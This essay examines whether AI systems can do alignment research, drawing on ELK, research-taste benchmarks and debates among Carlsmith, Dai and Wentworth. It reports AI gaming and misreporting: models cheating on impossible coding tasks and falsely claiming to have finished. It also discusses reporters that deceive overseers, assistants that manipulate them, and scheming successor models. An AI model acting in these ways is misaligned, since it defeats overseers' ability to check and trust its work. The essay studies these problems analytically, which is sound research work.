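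Even 37% is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. An agent that first reads the paper describing a defence can at least try to adapt to it, which a fixed procedure can't do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed methods for testing the robustness of language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, which worked because they could measure whether each change raised the score.

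The AutoAdvExBench scores are from 2025, and AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws in ordinary software. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found rapid growth in cyber ability across the models, methods and independent data it examined, according to CyberScoop. The institute is now preparing harder tests, some with active defenders. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the company's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models because it can find complex flaws and combine them into complete attacks. That is a developer's judgement of its own product, but Mythos also did far better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, although with occasional hints from people, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos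 and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

AI systems therefore seem able to think adversarially about software, but it is less clear whether they can do the same for alignment. Both tasks start with identifying a design's assumptions. A security researcher might ask whether an attacker could read the password file, and an alignment researcher might ask whether staged lies resemble the lies a model would tell unprompted. The skill should carry over best to proposals that people can build and test, because an AI that finds a lie a probe misses, or a way for a model to escape a control scheme, can demonstrate the failure.

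Many alignment proposals can't be tested like that yet. According to an article that Willison (2026) quotes, AI is good at finding software flaws partly because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, so an agent can keep trying for as long as it's allowed to. Pope argues that alignment mostly lacks such clear signals, and gives the example of a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted AI to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to treat that happiness as its own reward. Yudkowsky objected that the AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's proposal would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection depends on untested beliefs about how rewards affect an AI.

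An experiment may not settle such a dispute either. Some researchers worried that training could produce "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that take over the training process. Someone built a toy system with 16 dimensions in which this happened. About two and a half years later, Ulisse Mini repeated the experiment with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger systems are less prone to the problem. Real AI models are vastly larger than either system, and people drew different conclusions from the results. An AI system could produce many more such objections and toy examples, but someone would still have to judge which ones matter for real models.

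The cyber tests also measure attacking more than designing. An AI that breaks into software has shown something like Yudkowsky's ordinary paranoia, used for attack. To show the deeper skill, it would have to design a system that depends on few assumptions and stays secure while capable people try to break it. That takes much longer to test, and an AI has less good work to learn from. The literature on image classifiers, for example, includes thousands of papers that propose defences, but only a few of those defences have withstood later attacks.

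## What does it take to pose a good problem where a field has no agreed methods?

Unlike researchers who attack image classifiers, alignment researchers often can't agree on whether an attempt worked. Many call their field "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has no shared problems, methods or standards of success. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science works within a paradigm, a past achievement that its members accept as a model for further research.

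Kuhn compared research within a paradigm to solving puzzles. Researchers can assume a solution exists and know what one would look like, so a failure counts against the researcher rather than the puzzle. Without a paradigm, people in the same field disagree even about what they should explain. One of Kuhn's examples is optics before Newton, when rival schools held different theories of light and each author had to build up the subject from its foundations. Anyone entering such a field has to start by turning a vague concern into a question that research can make progress on.

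### What machine learning supplies

Researchers in mainstream machine learning have much of the problem posed for them. A typical project starts with a dataset, a metric (the rule for scoring) and a baseline (the score to beat). The ImageNet competition, for example, gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Nobody had to argue about whether this was progress, and anyone who wanted to improve on AlexNet could use the same photographs and scoring rule, with 15.3% as the new baseline.

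This way of working assumes that developers have a trustworthy signal, such as correct labels, to train a model on. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that for tasks at the edge of human knowledge, developers may only have a signal that differs systematically from the true one. It compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. A rising score on such a signal would not prove that there had been progress.

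Anthropic says its alignment team often meets AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks but struggle to find work they could do today that developers would find useful later. The team says it faces the same challenge. This suggests that people who are good at machine learning can get stuck on formulating problems, although they may lack familiarity with the field rather than ability.

### How a worry became a defined problem

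The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, produced one of the field's best-known problem formulations in December 2021. The original worry was that a powerful AI system might know something important and not tell its users. That worry is hard to research as stated, because it is unclear what "know" means, which facts matter and what would count as telling.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) begins with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but many of the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow. Inventing such an example takes an ability to simplify, because it has to be small enough to reason about and still contain the difficulty. The paper also limits the problem to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, so nobody has to settle what the AI is "trying"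 to do or whether it is "lying".

They then specified how the system works. Its main part is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to high ratings. A plan that swaps the diamond for a good fake therefore gets the same rating as one that protects it. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap somewhere in its computation. Working this out takes causal reasoning about how the parts of a system interact, a skill that good engineers also have.

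The simplest remedy, which someone with ordinary machine learning skill could propose, is to add a reporter. This second output would use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on scenes where people are sure of the answer and hope it also answers honestly in scenes people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues then asked what else the training could produce, and described two reporters. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

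| What happens | What people would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps a thief out | still there | still there | still there |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | still there | gone | still there |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so developers can't tell from a perfect training score which one they have. Human mistakes make this worse. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 training scenes and the human simulator copies every mistake, it scores 100% while the honest reporter scores 99.5%. To notice this problem, researchers need the adversarial habit of looking for a bad model that would pass the same test.

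Finally, the problem needed a standard for judging solutions. Christiano and colleagues set up a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would produce a bad reporter. The case doesn't have to be likely, but the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong and that it knows this. The builder's method may use only slightly more computation than training the system without it. These rules let people reject a proposal on paper, before anyone has built an AI that could fool them. Someone who has always worked with a ready-made metric may have had little practice inventing such a test.

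The game narrows the problem over several rounds. The builder suggests that one person should operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label the footage truthfully. The breaker replies that a reporter could simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person might think of but misses tricks that no person understands. The builder then suggests that AI assistants could teach people more science. The breaker answers that training may discover facts more efficiently than any assistant can explain them, so the predictor could still know more than people do. When the builder proposes searching directly for the picture of the world that would give people the best predictions, the breaker points out that this picture might not contain anything called a "diamond". That left the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which ARC calls "ontology identification".

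*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes its main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult and important. ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. When it invited outsiders to submit proposals, it could still describe a failure case for every method it had thought of.

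The formulation did let other people work on the problem. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a practical project on it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) tested whether probes could still find the right answer inside models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, wrote that the field still lacked a precise framework for what this research should aim for. They gave a mathematical definition and proved that if developers select a model only for capable behaviour, they can't be certain it is honest. This holds even if all their training feedback is correct, as long as they would make mistakes in some situation outside training. Their definition relied on the assumption that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables.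 That assumption sets aside the mismatch of concepts on which ARC's own search had ended, so more than four years later the hardest part of the problem still had no agreed statement.

### Do researchers avoid the hard problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) accuses most of his colleagues of "streetlighting", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He gives two explanations for this and illustrates both with eliciting latent knowledge.

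One reason researchers may cluster on easier problems is selection. A newcomer who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge may correctly conclude that she is getting nowhere and switch topics, while one who picks an easier problem has something to show funders and stays. Suppose 50 people start on each kind of problem, and after a year 10% of the first group and 80% of the second feel that they are making progress. If everyone else leaves, 5 people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, regardless of which problem matters more. Wentworth concedes that, under this model, the easy problems could also be the right ones to work on.

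Wentworth's other explanation is that people "flinch away". Someone studying the vault might notice that tampering destroys the feedback that ordinary research relies on, and briefly wonder whether a solution could do without trustworthy sensors. She sees no way to begin, so she goes back to an easier question and later comes up with a reason why that question was worth studying. Wentworth thinks people usually need roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc to see how to begin on the harder question.

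In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, he said he mainly meant a broad knowledge of applied mathematics, because people usually get started by noticing an analogy and borrowing tools from another field. Another participant thought other skills were necessary, including inventing new concepts, noticing one's own confusion and tolerating it for years, as Einstein did in physics. A third had not yet seen convincing results from people who had these qualities but were not also visibly very clever. Whoever is right, none of these abilities is specific to alignment.

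Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems. A later reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy, is sensible prioritisation. Wentworth's selection model can't be used to settle this, because it predicts the same drift towards easy problems whichever of them is right. The reviewer also wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

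One researcher who prefers experiments called Wentworth's example "massively overconfident", because theoretical worst cases don't rule out an untidy combination of methods that works in practice. The researcher thought people often declare that trial and error has failed when they have only given up at the first obstacle. A strong impossibility theorem could rule out a whole class of solutions, the researcher accepted, but nobody had one here. Friedl and colleagues have since proved such a theorem, but it shows only that methods that judge a model by its behaviour can't provide certainty. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, or methods that usually work.

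*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* similarly predicts that alignment will advance through experiments, often using crude tricks and intuition, because nearly all progress in deep learning came that way. The history is relevant, but deep learning developers could see whether a trick had made a model more capable. In the vault example, a trick that makes the reporter honest can look the same as one that makes it a better human simulator.

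Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expects it to have. Interpretability researchers run experiments, so his complaint is about which experiments people choose.

### When an experiment measures something else

Even with a well-chosen question, an experiment may not measure what researchers think it measures. A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research gave an example from biology. The reader had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. A scientist who trusted only experiments could repeat both, get the same numbers and conclude that the result depends on the method. The reader thought the experiment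 with the shorter time had wrongly assumed that reabsorption is complete once the chemicals clear the gap between the cells. The gap clears earlier than that, so timing the clearing gives too low a figure.

Repeating an experiment doesn't expose this kind of mistake. Someone has to ask what else could have produced the number. The human simulator is a clear example, because its perfect training score measures agreement with people but looks like a measure of honesty. The reader suspected that some published alignment experiments have the same flaw.

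Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science takes a lot of this thinking, and inferred that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at it, because they also want AI to do biology and other sciences. The reader was less confident that training would work, because a person can usually check a missing idea that an AI points out but can't confirm its report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same difficulty arises when people ask an AI for a more efficient model design, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding ideas back. On this point the argument counts against a separate alignment skill, since both Carlsmith and the reader regard noticing a mistaken measurement as part of being a good scientist.

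### A difference of kind, of degree or of age?

Parts of alignment research have acquired standard methods, which should be impossible if the field were different in kind from other AI research. Researchers now often study "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave, like the ones that answered wrongly when they saw "Bob". They also run automated behavioural audits, in which one AI model puts another through many invented situations and a third grades the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025. With such a tool, a newcomer can change how a model is trained, run the audit again and compare the scores, much as they would in any machine learning project.

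Experiments like OpenAI's, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, have become just as standardised. The researchers have the correct answers but hide them during training. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, weak supervision has closed half the gap between 60% and 90%. These experiments give later researchers a dataset, a metric and a baseline. But researchers can't learn from a better score how well the weak model stands in for human supervisors.

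Capabilities research has also sometimes needed a new question. Around 2020, many language model researchers were asking which design would do best on a particular test. Jared Kaplan and colleagues asked instead how a model's prediction error changes as developers make it larger or give it more data and computation. They found that when data and computation are not the limit, error is roughly proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model. Making a model ten times larger therefore cuts the error by about 16%. Anyone with enough computing power could now test a numerical prediction of how much better a bigger model would be.

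Few people saw the value of this at first. A commenter on Wentworth's post recalled that Kaplan's paper went almost unnoticed when it appeared, and that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, because making a model bigger did not seem novel. It was unclear then whether a program that could write a news story about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence or a curiosity. Backing that line of research meant judging an unsettled question, as backing a line of alignment research does.

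The skills therefore differ in degree. Both fields need people who can pose new problems, but a capabilities researcher can have a good career improving scores on other people's problems, while an alignment researcher is more likely to have to pose their own. Part of this difference exists because alignment is a young field, and that part should shrink as more topics get standard methods, but age doesn't explain all of it. Kaplan's question came with a measurement that could have shown within months that it was unhelpful. The vault problem concerns an AI that has information the people checking it lack, and researchers can only approximate that case with models whose hidden information they already know. An AI system that had practised only on ready-made problems could probably run audits and improve supervision scores, but that would be little evidence that it could have come up with the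 two reporters.

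## Does alignment research need philosophical judgement and research taste?

Christiano and colleagues limited their vault problem to plain facts so that they would not have to decide what counts as lying. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that alignment can avoid such questions for long. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argues that a good long-term future seems to require the right answers to many hard philosophical questions.

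Dai could think of five ways for AI to turn out well anyway. People could answer the questions first and program the answers in. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, which Dai calls solving "metaphilosophy", and program that understanding in. AI could learn philosophy from people. Everyone could agree to halt technological progress while people think, perhaps for thousands or millions of years. Or AI systems could obey users who care about philosophy, and keep those users safe until they find the answers. Dai thinks something would likely go wrong on any of these routes because of competition and the difficulty of coordinating.

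### Why philosophical ability is hard to train

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. Unlike mathematicians, who can end a dispute with a proof, philosophers may never know whether there are further arguments they haven't heard.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, judging them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to past arguments. Developers might train a model to copy people's judgements and then search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai fears that this would leave out the other two activities. People have written too few good new arguments for a model to learn how to propose them, and the gradual change happens inside people's heads, where nobody can record it. A model trained on everything people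 had written about slavery by 1700 might predict exactly how readers of the time would rate an argument, yet never conclude that slavery should be abolished. Developers in 1700 who shared those readers' views could not have found the fault, because the model's ratings would have matched their own.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. It points out that philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI could do it quickly, and that people must have some ability to learn philosophical truths, which AI could plausibly copy. That may be right, but Dai worries that nobody could tell whether AI had copied that ability well enough.

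Dai illustrates the problem in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* with image generators, which at the time often drew hands with four or six fingers but have since become much better. Developers could expect this improvement because anyone can spot a bad hand, hand anatomy is well understood, and people can take more photographs. Dai argues that philosophy has the same shortage of good training data but none of these advantages.

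A commenter replied that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. If they couldn't notice, the commenter saw this as a case of the general problem that AI may learn to give answers that only look good, like ARC's human simulator. Dai answered that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but might not recover if people locked in their current values. This explains why he prioritizes philosophy, but it doesn't show that only philosophy is hard to check.

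### A design that depends on a philosophical answer

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI research assistant that has to ask a human overseer before it does anything risky. Before it asks to start a large training run, the assistant can predict how she will respond. She will approve if it describes the benefits first and refuse if it describes the risks first, though both descriptions are true and complete. The assistant could ask which order she prefers, but it can also predict how the wording of that question will influence her.

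Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, gives this as one reason an AI can't always rely on asking people what they would mind to avoid manipulating them. In other cases, the situation may be too complicated for a person to understand, or there may be no time to ask. The developers therefore have to decide beforehand what to train the assistant to treat as manipulation, and every simple rule has a problem.

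| The assistant manipulates its overseer if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| it changes what she wants | this forbids good advice |
| it tells her something false | this allows a misleading selection of true facts |
| she would object if she knew how it chose its words | her reaction depends on who explains this to her, and how |

A good engineer could train the assistant on any of these rules, but knowing how to train a model doesn't help much in choosing between them. The problem also affects designs that don't mention manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that people's goals are partly undecided and open to influence. An AI meant to help people achieve their goals therefore needs a way to tell advice from manipulation.

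### How much philosophy does a research assistant need?

In the comments under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was most optimistic about AI that accepts correction from its overseers. In his view, if enough overseers cared about philosophy, they would know that their values could drift and would tell the AI to be careful. The AI could then help them with the philosophy, which should make it easier.

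Dai doubted that it would help much. He expected companies to put more money into technical ability than into philosophical ability, so AI could speed up technology more than the wisdom to use it. Shah thought the gap might even shrink, because people are barely capable of philosophy and AI might have more room to improve on them there, but he called his intuitions about this fragile and probably wrong. He also accepted that good overseers and an obedient AI might not stop someone from deliberately using AI to corrupt other people's values.

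Another commenter compared alignment to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Physicists made it their most precise theory even though its mathematics is still inconsistent. The commenter suspected that alignment researchers could also make adequate progress without solving every philosophical problem.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, takes a position between Dai and Shah. He thinks that an AI needs no subtle philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill people, copy itself out of the laboratory or lie about its motives, and that people make philosophical mistakes all the time but can usually correct them later. He would start with AI systems that don't do these obviously bad things and use them for research, including much conceptual research, such as the argument that a new system is safe to release. They could then help people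 build systems for the questions that need better philosophy. His main exception is manipulation, which developers can't leave until later because the AI research assistants may themselves be able to manipulate the people who rely on them.

For such questions, Carlsmith wants AI to do what he calls "human-like philosophy". He sees philosophy partly as a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, and thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend concepts such as honesty. In that case, an AI should extend them in ways that people would endorse after reflection. He compares teaching this to raising someone in a culture. By contrast, he expects that even aliens would arrive at much the same methods for judging whether a new technology is safe.

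Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of good philosophical judgement, and worries more about whether it will use that ability. He takes the same view of alignment research in general. But he adds that developers might need the ability sooner, and that developing it by then may take specialised training data. An AI could therefore be excellent at machine learning for some time before its philosophical judgement was any good.

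Dai replied in January 2026 that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree about it so much. He argued that developers who choose one tradition impose it on everyone else, while copying every tradition would reproduce the mistakes too. He also doubted that human ratings would remain a safe guide once a much more capable AI was trying to score well on them.

Both men are mostly discussing what AI will need when it acts in the world, which is more than a researcher needs. An AI that compares lie-detecting probes can use someone else's definition of lying. It needs philosophical judgement if it has to choose the definition itself, or decide what developers should train a model to do. Someone who designs a commercial product also has to decide what "helpful" means, but customers will soon complain about a bad answer. They may not complain if the assistant is good at manipulating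 them.

One reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that even philosophical judgement comes from practical work. The reader wrote that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning, and that building a company had cleared up more confusions than thinking alone could have. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified this way. The reader answered that "Why do people do things?" is an empirical question. That applies to some of philosophy but would not help much in choosing between the three rules.

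### Taste and the results that train it

Philosophical judgement helps researchers decide what a question means. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. The definition in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also includes judging what to read.

People can improve their taste by comparing what they expected with what happened, but this takes many results. Suppose one researcher correctly predicts which of two ideas will work better 60% of the time, and another just guesses. It takes about 150 predictions to have a good chance of telling them apart. Getting that many results takes about three years at one a week, and 300 years at one every two years.

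Capabilities researchers often get quick results, and so do alignment researchers when they test which of two probes better detects staged lies. But alignment researchers may never find out whether their work on probes was worthwhile, because if an AI deceives them successfully, they will think their methods worked.

Capabilities researchers sometimes work without quick results. Those who backed larger language models around 2020 waited years to learn how much the extra size would improve the models, but they did find out. Capabilities research therefore needs taste for questions with slow results as well as quick ones, but it needs much less taste for questions that may never get a result.

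Carlsmith suggests that people can prepare for some questions that take a long time to answer by practising on similar ones that can be answered sooner. For example, they can grade short-term forecasts before trusting long-term ones, or test safety arguments on systems that could do less damage. He sees no equivalent in philosophy, especially in ethics, where people can observe that a consensus has formed but not whether it is right.

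### Can AI predict which ideas will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, measured research taste using questions that already have results. They gave AI models pairs of research ideas, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and asked which would work better. Each pair came from a conference paper that had tested both ideas, and the correct answer was the idea that performed better on more benchmarks.

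The best system was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers. It picked the winning idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Wen and colleagues found that the system did about as well when the older idea had won. They checked this because published methods have usually beaten older ones, so a model could do well just by picking the newer idea. The system also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas.

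Without the special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing. However, they presented each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Guessing at random each time would score only 25% under this rule, so GPT-4.1 may have had some judgement even without the training.

They also asked 25 researchers to predict the results of 45 of the harder pairs, with five people judging each pair. The topics were in the researchers' own areas and included alignment.

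| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 27 |
| Trained system | 29 |

The experts did no better than chance, but with only 45 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The experts also spent only nine minutes on a typical pair and judged other people's ideas from a summary. They hardly agreed with one another either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, compared with 69% if five people answered by tossing coins.

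Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that even a small model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will perform better. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable values). It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, which did not have this training. Even the "hard" pairs were about one standard deviation apart on their leaderboard, so the task did not include close contests.

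These results suggest that laboratories can train taste when they have thousands of past results to train on. However, the most accurate models gave verdicts without reasons, a limit that matters more for alignment. When Mule and colleagues trained their model to explain its choice, accuracy fell to about 71%, and GPT-4.1 scored only 48% after Wen and colleagues trained it on its own explanations. A laboratory can try a model's suggestion for filtering data and ignore the reasons, but if the model recommends a research direction that nobody can test yet, people can judge it only by the model's reasons.

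### Can AI choose its own experiments?

Choosing between two finished ideas is easier than coming up with good ones. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small experiments, predict the results and rank the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate program then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so that bad rankings could be detected. Three other AI models judged the outcomes.

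The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but thought only 73 of these were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourites more often than random choices would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than picking the experiment the model had written down first. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the plans, predicted the results about as accurately as the copy that had designed the experiments. So the models could produce worthwhile experiments, but there was little evidence that they could identify which ones were worth running.

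Kanke relied on AI judges, which might share the blind spots of the models they judged. Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work of human researchers in four research areas, some established and some new. They measured how well the proposals covered the papers that the researchers cited and the ideas they pursued. The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. They often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approach.

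A test of research taste can penalise good ideas if it measures agreement with other researchers. *Priced Guidance* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge compares a proposed idea with a real paper and passes the idea if it follows the same direction and makes about as much sense. An idea that was better than the paper but went in a different direction would fail. This may not matter much in an established field, where researchers have already dropped many of the directions that don't work. But Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. If he is right, an AI with excellent taste would do badly on such a test.

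Zhong and colleagues partly checked for this by asking human experts to review AI proposals and human papers without telling them which was which. The AI proposals trailed the human papers most on likelihood of success, and those that matched no human paper did worst, so the models probably had not found good directions that everyone else had missed. But expert review is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. If half the reviewers share Habryka's low opinion of Chris Olah's interpretability research and half share Ngo's high one, a proposal to continue Olah's work will get a middling score, which is wrong on either view.

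### Testing conceptual reasoning when experts disagree

A test of conceptual reasoning can avoid this problem if it uses only questions with agreed answers. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues built a set of questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, and separated the questions with agreed answers from the disputed ones. Decision theory matters for alignment because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI with the wrong approach to it could behave disastrously in a conflict or negotiation.

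Their questions concern puzzles like Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already inside. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one.

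Questions about what each decision theory recommends have agreed answers, so they test a model's reasoning. Which theory to follow is disputed, so a model's answer shows only which one it favours. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to favour evidential decision theory. Good reasoning might lead to that theory, or the stronger models might have learned from similar texts. Even a perfect score on those questions would not show which explanation is correct.

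## Is the difficulty a missing skill or a missing way to check the work?

Oesterheld and colleagues could grade a model's answers only where experts agreed on the right ones. This suggests a simpler explanation of why alignment research looks special. It may require ordinary scientific abilities, but researchers may lack a way to tell good work from bad. If so, a laboratory with an excellent automated capabilities researcher might already have a good alignment researcher and be unable to confirm it.

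### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

| Kind | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | a score improves | making a model cheat less often on coding tests |
| Normal science | experiments, predictions and mathematics | finding that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave in other ways too |
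| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing | proposing a way to supervise AI that nobody can try yet |

A lot of capabilities research is "number-go-up" work, which aims to improve a measurable score. Carlsmith thinks some of it is normal science, though, because someone has to interpret results and choose between experiments. He also counts a lot of alignment research as normal science, with unusually good tools. Researchers can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and they can run experiments at the speed of a computer, often with less computing power than capabilities researchers need. He therefore expects this work to be about as hard to evaluate, and so to automate, as physics or biology.

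Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how the work can be checked, not by the skills that produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. By the same definition, a guess about politics in 2080 is conceptual research, even if it takes little skill.

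Research can also move from conceptual to empirical while the skill behind it stays the same. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question to make it easier for a human judge to pick the right answer. At the time, people could mostly only argue about whether this would work. Researchers can now run such debates on questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. Coming up with the idea took the same thought whether or not it could be tested. So the large amount of conceptual research in alignment shows that the work is hard to check, but it doesn't show that the work takes a special talent.

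Carlsmith's point that companies have commercial reasons to solve such problems also applies here, but he sees limits. A company can redo a training run ruined by a mistake, but it might not get a second chance if a mistaken argument convinces it that a dangerous system is safe. Companies may also automate capabilities research before sciences like biology, in which case the better methods of checking could arrive too late.

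### How convincing research could be wrong

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examine how poor checking could affect a laboratory that hands alignment research to AI. They assume that the AI isn't scheming.

In the paper's scenario, human researchers and copies of a model called Agent N study its successor, Agent N+1. They combine their results into an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. One overconfident assessment can therefore lead to a scheming model helping to assess its successor.

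Some of the work in an assessment is "crisp", meaning that experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly. Writing the code for an experiment is an example. Other tasks are "fuzzy", meaning that they have no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

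One such task is judging how much proxy evidence reveals about a possibly dangerous model. A laboratory can't give the model a real chance to do serious harm, so it uses honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. Other such tasks are combining many uncertain results into one estimate and deciding which research to fund. Work that looks well defined can also require judgement. For example, an AI that searches another model for failures has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up each situation and how to interpret the model's response.

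Scientists have often made bad judgements and corrected them later. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on correcting their mistakes this way, because the event that reveals an assessment was overconfident may be the catastrophe the assessment was supposed to rule out.

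Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder to find than a human researcher's. An AI may make errors no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. AI also produces more research than people can review carefully, and copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

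The remaining reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, of which 80 contain an obvious error and 20 a subtle one, and reviewers catch all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. If training then eliminates the obvious errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but reviewers go from catching 80% of the errors to catching none. Because they no longer find anything wrong, they may trust the AI far too much.

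For now, many errors are easy to spot. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. They expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify, which is plausible but still a forecast. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, so AI differs from them in degree in this respect.

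### Several papers with the same flaw

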